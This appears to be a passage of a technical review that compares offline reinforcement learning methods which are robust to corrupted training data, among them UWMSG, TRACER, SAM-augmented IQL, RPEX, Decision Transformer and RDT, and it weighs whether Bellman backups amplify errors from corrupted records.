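No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of dHε. For example, in a table with 100 state-action pairs, at least one pair has no more than 1% of the records. An adversary who may change 0.1% of the data can change a tenth of that pair's records and move its average reward by 0.1. Suppose the records show a reward of 0.1 per step for that pair, while another pair's reward is 0.05. The first pair is better if its records are true, but its real reward is zero if the adversary faked them. Whichever pair the learner prefers, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, or 50 over 1,000 steps if the agent can keep repeating the action.

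The horizon enters this bound because the agent repeats a bad choice, not because of backups, so a learner that never bootstraps faces the same limit. There is no useful guarantee once d reaches 1/ε, which takes only four features at the benchmark's 30% corruption rate. Algorithms can do much better in practice because random corruption does not concentrate on the rarest pair.

Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm does use backups. It splits the data into H parts, starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards, fitting each step's rewards plus the next step's estimated values with a regression method that tolerates outliers. If the data cover every direction of the features with strength at least ξ, the loss that no amount of extra data can remove is at most of the order

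(σ + H) H² ε/ξ

where σ is the noise in the rewards. One factor of H appears because the targets are sums of up to H rewards, so the regression has larger numbers to get wrong. Another comes from adding up the regression errors: if each step's error is at most e, the policy loses at most 2He. The remaining factor comes from splitting the data, presumably because in the worst case all the false records land in one part.

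With the best possible coverage, ξ is about 1/d, so the upper bound is about H³dε, while the lower bound is dHε. For H = 1,000 steps, the two bounds differ by a factor of a million, so the theory doesn't settle how much of the damage backups add and how much is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues bounded the accumulation but didn't measure it, since they trained no agents and their one simulation compares the sizes of penalty terms.

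When the data do not cover everything, their algorithm must also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and setting that penalty requires knowing ε. They prove that some knowledge of ε is necessary. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records of a choice between two actions. Action B appears 900 times and has a reward of 1 in half of them. Action A appears 100 times and has a reward of 1 every time. If the data are clean, A is better. But an adversary able to corrupt 10% of the records could have changed every one of A's rewards from 0 to 1. A learner that does well on clean data has to choose A, and if the rewards were changed, it gets 0.5 less on average than it would by choosing B. No rule for weighting records can distinguish these cases using the dataset alone, so the methods below can work only when corruption leaves some visible trace.

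### When one false step changes all the later ones

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary that acts during data collection instead of afterwards. The adversary changes the reward and next state before the data collector sees them, so the rest of the episode changes too. If a hacked navigation signal sends a car down the wrong street at step 3, every later record changes. From the records alone, it is hard to tell whether a change at step 50 comes from interference at step 50 or at step 3.

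Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether each record breaks the true rules of the environment. For a record of (s, a), they take any function g of the next state and compare two backups:

ζᵢ = (true backup of g)(s, a) − (corrupted backup of g)(s, a)

The cumulative corruption ζ bounds the sum of the absolute values over all n episodes and H steps. In the example, only step 3 contributes, because the later records correctly describe what happens on the wrong street. "Cumulative" refers to damage in the data, not to errors in the learned values, which could be large even when ζ is small.

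### Weights that limit the pull of rare records

Ordinary least squares gives every record the same say. Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

The uncertainty uᵢ measures how much two candidate value functions can differ at record i relative to their difference over the whole dataset. In a table, u is about 1/√n for a state-action pair with n records. If α = 0.1 and a pair has four records, u is 0.5 and σ² is 5, so each record counts for a fifth. But reducing the weights leaves less effective data, which raises u again. The algorithm therefore recalculates σ², which rises from 5 to 11.2 and then 16.7, and stops after a round in which no σ² has more than doubled.

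This protects the rarely visited pairs that Zhang and colleagues' adversary would attack. But uᵢ depends only on the state and action, so records of the same pair get the same weight even if some have a false reward or next state. In a table, the weights therefore don't change the fitted average. They do help when pairs share parameters, because a few false records in a thinly covered region then have less influence on the values elsewhere.

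The full algorithm again works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With α set in inverse proportion to ζ, the loss from corruption is at most of the order ζ/(nC), where C measures coverage. The horizon enters this term only through the sum over steps in ζ, partly because Ye and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1. The term nearly matches a lower bound they prove for linear models. Under their assumptions, damage from different steps therefore adds up rather than multiplying. But one of those assumptions is Bellman completeness, which also rules out amplification in fitted Q-iteration. The algorithm also requires the value of ζ, and if a fixed share of the data is corrupted, ζ grows with n, so the bound never shrinks to zero.

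### UWMSG

The practical version, Uncertainty-Weighted MSG (UWMSG), trains ten critics with separate targets, as MSG does, but divides each squared TD error by σ(s, a)². σ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates for (s, a) multiplied by a constant μ and kept between 1 and 10, so a record can lose up to 99% of its weight. This rule comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a gentler one that uses the standard deviation to set σ² rather than σ. The theory requires repeating the calculation until the weights settle, but the program doesn't do this.

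UWMSG's weights don't distinguish doubt that began at the current record from doubt that began at a later one, so they can also down-weight correct records. The theory doesn't cover this side effect. It arises because each critic has its own target, so disagreement about a next state passes back through the backup just as an error does. Suppose the critics disagree by 10 at a false record and μ is 0.5. Then σ is 5, and the record counts for 1/25 of its normal weight. In a deterministic chain with γ = 0.99, the disagreement 69 steps earlier is still about 5, so a correct record there counts for only 16% of its normal weight.

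A small weight also does not remove a false record. On Walker2d, training for 3 million steps with batches of 256 uses each of about 300,000 records roughly 2,500 times. Even at 1% of its normal weight, a false record has as much influence as about 25 uses at full weight, so a sufficiently flexible network could still learn it eventually.

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on the usual three robots with false rewards or next states, using ten random seeds. Its return averaged 2,213, against 1,084 for MSG, 630 for EDAC and 607 for SAC-N, which is EDAC without its extra loss term. The 104% gain over MSG depends heavily on HalfCheetah, where returns are numerically larger. On the other two robots, the average gain was 53%. Some of the gain over MSG may also come from tuning, since Ye and colleagues chose μ for each task from five values, and MSG has no such setting.

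In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, UWMSG raised MSG's average from 17.0 to 34.0 under random corruption and from 13.7 to 20.0 under adversarial corruption. Both averages are still below ordinary IQL's, and UWMSG remained weak when the states or next states were wrong. Its weakness on false next states counts more against it, because its theory covers them but not false states. The benchmark's heavier corruption may explain part of this weakness. In their own tests with random false next states, Ye and colleagues corrupted 10% of the records at scale 0.5 on Walker2d and Hopper, compared with 30% at scale 1 in the benchmark.

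### The same postulate, with names

Ye and colleagues also plotted learning curves and identified algorithms that are unnamed in the Robust IQL appendix. In some cases EDAC and SAC-N improved at first and then declined sharply, while UWMSG stayed stable. Ye and colleagues posit that learning from TD errors causes this pattern, because the effect of corruption has to accumulate before it can destroy performance.

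This postulate is nearly the same as the Robust IQL paper's, and the two papers share authors, so it is not independent support. Ye and colleagues also did not compare the critics' estimates with true values during training. They used the same discount factor and target-network speed as the later benchmark, so a late collapse is just as hard to explain by errors that merely add up.

UWMSG's stability is consistent with the postulate, since the method keeps the backup and reduces the influence of doubtful targets. But its weights also weaken updates wherever the critics disagree, even if the records are accurate, which could slow the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues found on clean data. The learning curves cannot separate these two effects.

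### TRACER: a distribution in place of a single value

UWMSG measures uncertainty by comparing ten point estimates. TRACER, the method in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, uses networks that predict a distribution of returns for each record. As in Bayesian inference, it uses the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence to update that distribution.

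Training combines several losses:

- A backup moves the predicted returns towards r plus the discounted returns predicted for the next state. It uses the Huber loss from Robust IQL, adapted to distributions.
- Additional networks try to reconstruct the action, reward and state from the predicted returns and the rest of the record.
- Another loss penalizes the value networks if the predicted returns change much when a reconstructed entry replaces the recorded one.

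TRACER then calculates the entropy of the predicted returns, a measure of how spread out they are. It assumes that corrupted records produce higher entropy, so it gives high-entropy records less weight in training. Because the recorded reward is one of the inputs, two records of the same state and action can get different weights if their rewards differ, which UWMSG's rule does not allow. The paper leaves the next state out of the inputs to keep them simple, so a false next state can affect the entropy only indirectly, through the backup.

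High entropy can also come from real randomness in the returns. If an action really leads to a return of 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, a correct distribution is wide, and TRACER could down-weight records that are all true. As with the Huber loss, the benchmark hardly tests this danger because its robots are deterministic. The paper reports clearly better scores than earlier methods, both with one kind of corruption and with several at once. These scores measure how well the policies perform, and entropy measures the spread of the predictions rather than their distance from the true values, so neither shows whether TRACER reduced accumulated error.

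### Flatter minima

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, by Le Xu and Jiayu Chen, keeps every record at full weight and changes the optimizer. Xu and Chen suspect that corrupted data create sharp minima in the loss, where a small change in the network's parameters makes the fit much worse. A network in a sharp minimum may fit its training data well but give poor value estimates elsewhere.

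Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat minima instead. Each update has two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move the network's weights a distance ρ uphill.
2. Calculate the gradient at this worse point, then use it to update the original weights.

Suppose two minima both have a loss of 0, and the loss at distance x is 50x² for one and 0.5x² for the other. An ordinary optimizer's objective is the same at both. Within a distance of ρ = 0.1, the highest loss is 0.5 for the sharp minimum and 0.005 for the flat one, so SAM favors the flat one. SAM needs a second gradient calculation for every update.

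Xu and Chen added SAM to IQL and RIQL, but only for the V network. They corrupted 30% of the data and tested two kinds of damage, false states alone and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards. The average scores over three robots and both kinds of damage, with three seeds each, were:

| Corruption | IQL | IQL + SAM | RIQL | RIQL + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
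| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 settings. RIQL got worse in four of its 12, although the paper claims consistent gains for it as well. On Hopper with the adversarial mixture, RIQL fell from 60.4 to 49.8, while IQL rose from 16.3 to 55.3. That rise accounts for almost half of IQL's total gain under adversarial corruption, but its size is very uncertain because the spread was 27.9 with only three seeds.

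In a test on HalfCheetah with false states, RIQL scored 26.0. Applying SAM to V raised the score to 29.0 on average over four values of ρ, while applying it to Q or to the actor lowered it to about 23. V supplies the next-state value in every target, so a smoother V could reduce the errors entering each backup. But V also sets the weights for imitation, so the gain could equally come from policy learning.

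There is little evidence for the diagnosis itself. Xu and Chen show one pair of plots in which the return varies more smoothly around the SAM solution on HalfCheetah, but their hypothesis concerns the loss for V, not the return. If corruption made the minima sharper, SAM should help more as corruption increases. On HalfCheetah, its advantage over plain IQL rose from 4.0 points with 20% of the states corrupted to 9.3 with 30%, then fell to 5.6 with 40% and 4.8 with 50%. They list no scores for clean data, so SAM may simply be a better optimizer for this task.

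They did not measure value errors or test false next states, the kind of damage that caused IQL's collapse on Hopper. Their explanation and the postulate could both be true, because sharpness concerns how a network fits one set of targets, and errors from a poor fit could still accumulate once that network is used to compute the next set.

### When new data arrive

An online learner can usually correct an overestimate by trying the action. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* tests what happens when the new data are corrupted too. The researchers pretrained IQL and RIQL on data with 30% random corruption, then let them act in the simulator. The simulator itself was unaltered, but the program corrupted half of the new trajectories when storing them.

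They trace the problem to the policy. On Hopper, corruption gave the pretrained policies heavy tails, meaning that they kept some probability on extreme actions. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, although RIQL is designed to handle heavy-tailed targets. (They report a kurtosis of about 0.3 for a policy trained on clean data, but their printed formula can't give a value below 1, so they probably used another convention.) Offline tests hide the problem because they use only the most probable action, but it appears when the policy has to explore.

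An earlier method, policy expansion (PEX), freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one beside it. Each proposes an action, and the program usually picks the one with the higher Q-value. The robust version, RPEX, adds a term proportional to the action's advantage divided by its probability. For an advantage of −1, this ratio is −2 if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.5, but −100 if the probability is 0.01. Bad actions from the tails therefore become much less likely. The average scores over 12 settings were:

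| Pretrained with | Before online training | Same algorithm continued | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 44.5 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Continuing with RIQL made performance worse on average, so new experience is not enough if it is recorded unreliably. The clearest case is again Hopper with false next states, where IQL started online training at 0.8 and reached only 6.0, or 13.4 with RPEX.

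The main experiments measure returns and the tails of the policy, not value errors, but one is relevant to error accumulation. Making more updates for each new trajectory normally speeds up learning, but on corrupted data it slightly lowered overall performance. It helped mainly when the actions were wrong, and false actions leave the Bellman target itself correct. One would expect this pattern if extra backups spread errors from false targets, although extra updates also give the networks more chances to memorize false records.

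## Sequence models: learning without the backup

Behavior cloning avoids Bellman backups but ignores rewards. Decision Transformer (DT), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, also avoids backups, but it uses rewards. If errors passing through backups cause the collapses on corrupted data, DT should not collapse on that data.

### Choosing actions by requested return

DT treats a trajectory as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. Each step has three parts: a state, an action and a return-to-go, which is the undiscounted sum of the recorded rewards from that step to the end of the episode. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) takes in up to 20 steps at a time. It predicts the current action from the earlier steps, the current state and the current return-to-go. Training minimizes the squared distance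 between predicted and recorded actions.

To run the trained model, the programmer requests a return. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) uses 3,600 for Hopper. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the requested return, and the model chooses an action like those in the data that were followed by the remaining amount of reward.

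The return-to-go obeys a rule that looks like a Bellman target:

Rₜ = rₜ + Rₜ₊₁

But Rₜ₊₁ is a sum of recorded rewards, whereas the V(s′) in a backup is the model's own estimate. Take a five-step episode that pays 1 per step, with the fourth reward wrongly recorded as −9:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| True return-to-go | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
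| Recorded return-to-go | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | 1 |

Every label up to step 4 is 10 too low. The error still spreads back along the trajectory, and without discounting it doesn't shrink. But the program calculates these labels once, before training, and training doesn't change them, so the error can't grow. The labels of other trajectories stay correct.

The wrong labels do harm by assigning a low return to good actions or a high return to poor ones. Under the benchmark's random rule, the reward errors have a standard deviation of about 9.5 per step, so their sum over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 300. A robot that earns 3 per step has a true return of 3,000 over those steps, so the errors rarely make a bad full-length episode look like a good one. Over the last ten steps, though, the standard deviation of the summed error is about 30, as large as the true return-to-go.

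A false state is an input to up to 20 predictions, while a false action is the label for its own step and an input to up to 19 later predictions. If 30% of the states are false, a 20-step input contains six false states on average, but the other 14 may help the model compensate.

### Joining trajectories

Suppose a dataset contains three trajectories. One goes from A through B to C and earns nothing. Another goes from A to E and earns 5. The last starts at D, passes through B and reaches a goal worth 10. The best plan from A is to go through B to the goal, but no trajectory does this. Q-learning can still find the plan, because one backup gives B a value of 10 and the next carries that value to A (ignoring discounting). DT has only two examples from A, with returns of 0 and 5. It goes to E if the programmer requests 5, but what it does if the programmer requests 10 depends on how the network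 generalizes.

Researchers call this joining "stitching". Omori and colleagues list DT's two main known weaknesses as its inability to stitch and its difficulty with randomness in the environment. For example, if a gamble returns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always returns 50, every recorded return of 100 comes from the gamble. DT therefore gambles when asked for a return of 100, and gets 10 on average. A backup averages over the outcomes, so it gives the safe action a higher value.

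The link at B can also spread errors. If the reward of 10 were false, backups would carry the error from D's trajectory to A, while DT's labels would contain it only in D's trajectory. A learner that joins trajectories through backups can't get the benefit without this risk.

Joining recorded routes should matter most in mazes, where a single route may cover only part of the way. Yang and colleagues tested DT on four AntMaze datasets at a corruption rate of 20%, with smaller changes to the states than in the robot experiments. DT scored 0.0 in all 16 settings, while IQL averaged 19.4 and RIQL 34.5. This fits the stitching explanation, but EDAC also scored 0.0 and CQL only 5.2, although both use backups. The comparison includes no clean data, so DT might have failed even without corruption.

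### Two comparisons on full datasets

On the three robots, Yang and colleagues found that DT averaged 46.0 under random corruption, against RIQL's 60.0, and 42.7 against 56.2 under adversarial corruption. DT nevertheless beat every other backup-based method they tested, including IQL. Xu and colleagues also used the full datasets with random corruption, but in their runs DT came out slightly ahead, with 48.9 against 47.0. The averages by type of damage explain most of the disagreement:

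| Damaged entry | DT (Yang et al.) | RIQL (Yang et al.) | DT (Xu et al.) | RIQL (Xu et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 51.1 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 22.7 |
| Action | 20.7 | 72.7 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Reward | 60.9 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 60.4 |
| Next state | 51.1 | 57.6 | – | – |

In both papers, DT outperforms RIQL when states are corrupted but does worse when actions or rewards are. The papers differ mainly in the size of these gaps.

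How the data are stored explains some of this. DT keeps each state only once, so corrupting states and corrupting next states do the same damage, and Yang and colleagues report the same DT score for both. For their backup-based methods, they stored states and next states as separate copies and corrupted them separately, while Xu and colleagues stored whole trajectories for every method. In a stored trajectory, a transition is damaged if either of its states is corrupted, so 51% of transitions contain a corrupted state instead of 30%. Trajectory storage therefore makes RIQL's data worse but leaves DT's unchanged.

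RIQL also scored lower in Xu and colleagues' runs with wrong actions or rewards, where storage makes no difference. They had trained it for 1 million steps instead of 3 million. They plotted its learning curve with wrong actions and concluded that it probably needed more training on the full datasets. Their full-data comparison is therefore unfair to RIQL. They include no test-score curves for DT, so their results don't show whether DT avoids the rise and fall that Yang and colleagues saw in other methods.

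The largest discrepancy is in DT's scores with false actions. On Hopper, DT scored 15.5 in one paper and 63.2 in the other at the same corruption rate and scale, and neither paper explains the difference. If Xu and colleagues' false-action average of 52.4 replaced the one in the RIQL paper, DT's overall average there would be about 54, and RIQL's lead over DT would shrink from 14 points to 6.

False rewards are the fairest test of the backup here because they enter the Bellman target directly and how the data is stored doesn't matter. In Yang and colleagues' results, IQL averages 59.1 with random rewards and 57.8 with flipped ones, while DT averages 60.9 and 56.8. DT therefore had no clear advantage over IQL, even though it uses no backup. Its advantage is much clearer with false next states, where IQL averages only 18.6, but RIQL, which still uses backups, does slightly better than DT there.

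### When data are scarce

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10% of the trajectories, which left 20,000 to 33,000 transitions per robot. Averaged over the three robots and the three kinds of random damage, the scores were:

| Algorithm | Full datasets | 10% of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 |
| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 |
| UWMSG | 35.6 | 10.6 |
| RIQL | 47.0 | 13.7 |
| DT | 48.9 | 21.2 |

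DT is clearly best on the small datasets, and undertraining is less likely to explain its lead here, because Xu and colleagues found 1 million steps sufficient for RIQL on datasets of this size. But scarce data also hurt BC, which uses no backups. It lost about two-thirds of its score, nearly as much as the backup-based methods, so error accumulation can't explain all of the fall in RIQL's score.

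They also tested data from Adroit, where a robot hand manipulates objects, and Kitchen, where a robot arm does. Each Adroit dataset contained only 50 expert trajectories. With random damage, DT averaged 80.6 on the Adroit datasets, BC 58.9 and RIQL 38.9. Imitation has an advantage when the demonstrations come from experts, so this gap is weak evidence about backups.

DT's lead also depends on the data. With 2% of the "medium" robot datasets, or about 20,000 transitions, DT averaged 34.8 and RIQL 35.1. The medium trajectories come from a single policy of moderate skill. Medium-replay data mix good and bad episodes, and DT may do so well there because requesting a high return can pick out the better ones.

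*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reports almost the opposite result on clean data, where DT needs more data than CQL to learn a competitive policy, though it is more robust. Both findings could be right if corruption damages CQL's value learning more than it damages DT's imitation, but the tasks and datasets also differ.

### Robust Decision Transformer

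Xu and colleagues' own method, Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), predicts rewards as well as actions and adds three defenses against false records.

RDT protects its inputs with embedding dropout. The model first turns each state, action and return-to-go into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, a random 10% or 20% of those numbers are set to zero so that the prediction can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropping whole states, or single coordinates of the raw state, worked less well because it discarded too much information.

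Gaussian weighting protects against false labels. If δ is the distance between the predicted and recorded action, the record's loss gets the weight

w = exp(−βδ²)

At β = 1, the setting for the three robots, an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 3 gets about 0.0001. A large error therefore has almost no influence, whereas under RIQL's Huber loss its influence only stops growing. The drawback is that a rare but excellent action can also look like an error. RDT weights rewards in the same way.

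This kind of weighting suits a learner with fixed labels. In a Bellman backup, a large TD error may come from an error in the recorded reward or next state, or from an error in the model's estimate of V(s′).

Iterative data correction changes the dataset itself. Halfway through training, RDT starts comparing each error with the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the errors:

z = (δ − μ)/σ

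If z is large enough, the model's prediction permanently replaces the recorded action or reward. After correcting a reward, the program recalculates the return-to-go labels, which can repair every earlier label in the trajectory. In a test with false actions, 80 to 90% of the actions flagged at the halfway point were false, and the corrected actions came close to the true ones.

The paper gives the rule as z > ζσ, with ζ set to 5 or 6. The extra σ looks like a misprint, but 30% of the labels are false, and a plain threshold of 6 could flag at most one label in 37 at a time, whatever the distribution of errors. The code may therefore use the rule as printed.

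Data correction brings back a limited form of bootstrapping, since the model's own predictions become training labels. But a predicted action doesn't depend on the label for the next step, so errors don't pass from one step's label to another's. Starting correction late also helps, because the detector is inaccurate early in training.

Across 27 settings with random damage, RDT averaged 57.8 and DT averaged 45.1. Under adversarial damage, the averages were 54.3 and 41.7. The largest improvement there was for false actions, where DT scored 22.1 and RDT scored 45.3. On the three robots with full datasets and random damage, RDT scored 53.3, only 4.4 points above DT.

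In tests on one task from each group, each defense alone improved the version of DT that predicts rewards. Gaussian weighting usually helped most, but no single defense matched the full combination. Reward prediction without any of the defenses helped when states and actions were false but hurt when rewards were false.

RDT requires some knowledge of how the data were corrupted. Xu and colleagues turned on action correction only when actions were corrupted, and reward correction only when rewards were. They chose the other settings for whole groups of tasks, so RDT received less tuning than RIQL. RDT doesn't correct states, because predicting them lowered performance on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks. In Kitchen, a state has 60 coordinates and an action has nine.

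### Repairing the data before training

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, tackled false states with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples. An ordinary diffusion model trained on partly false data soon learns to reproduce the errors, so they proceeded in three stages:

1. They added so much noise to every record that true and false ones looked nearly alike, and trained a first model only at that noise level and above. It then estimated how much noise each original record contained.
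2. They set aside the records with high estimates and trained a second model on the rest.
3. The second model repaired the suspect records with the help of the steps before and after them.

Any offline algorithm can then train on the repaired dataset. Over 12 tasks with random damage, most of them with little data, the average scores were:

| Algorithm | False states | After repair | False states, actions and rewards | After repair |
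|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| DT | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 69.1% for the three backup-based methods and 17.4% for DT and RDT. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the backup-based methods started from much lower scores. In points, the average gains were 11.9 and 7.9.

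Repair reduced DT's lead over IQL from about 14 points to 7 when all three entries were damaged. When only the states were false, the lead was 20 points before repair and 21 after. Repair should have closed the gap if corruption were the main reason that IQL trails DT. The repair was imperfect, but the lead that remained with false states is probably due largely to scarce data or to the transformer.

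Deleting false records instead of repairing them reversed the pattern. DT and RDT failed when trajectories had missing steps. The backup-based methods could still train on the remaining transitions, but they didn't fully recover, especially with small datasets.

### Is it the backup or the transformer?

Besides lacking the backup, DT differs from IQL in using a different network, taking up to 20 steps of input instead of one, and including a return-to-go among its inputs. Yang and colleagues attribute DT's strength with false states to the longer history. When Xu and colleagues varied the history length, a longer history helped in the Kitchen tasks, but performance on the three robots depended more on the return-to-go. Larger transformers improved scores on both the Kitchen and robot tasks.

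Xu and colleagues also replaced the policy networks in RIQL and UWMSG with transformers, leaving the value networks unchanged. RIQL improved considerably, especially on Adroit, while UWMSG did not. RIQL's critic learns independently of its policy, so the transformer can't have helped by reducing errors in the backups. Part of DT's advantage over ordinary RIQL must therefore come from its network or its use of history. Neither modified method outperformed RDT, but RDT has three extra defenses, so that comparison can't isolate the backup's effect either.

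Omori and colleagues trained ordinary behavior cloning (BC) on only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns, using a small network and no history. They used clean D4RL data but moved each episode's total reward to its last step. Filtered BC averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for DT, 40.8 for CQL and 38.7 for plain BC. Selecting trajectories by their returns was enough to match DT without a transformer or a backup.

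CQL's low score fits the idea that long chains of backups are a problem, since the reward had to travel back through the entire episode. Omori and colleagues note that CQL beats DT when the rewards stay at their original steps. But moving the rewards to the end of the episode also breaks the Markov assumption, because the final reward then depends on everything the robot did earlier, which the last state doesn't record. This could hurt CQL even if its backups added no error.

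No one has yet run an equally simple control on corrupted data. The three papers that compare DT with backup-based methods on such data share two authors, Rui Yang and Jiawei Xu, so an independent test would be valuable. The cleanest test would keep IQL's networks, inputs, storage and weighted imitation, and replace only the target r + γV(s′) with the recorded discounted return. It would not work with false next states, because the modified version never uses them. With false rewards or false starting states, both versions would train on the same damaged entries, so the difference in their scores would reflect the effect of the backup, including its ability to join trajectories.
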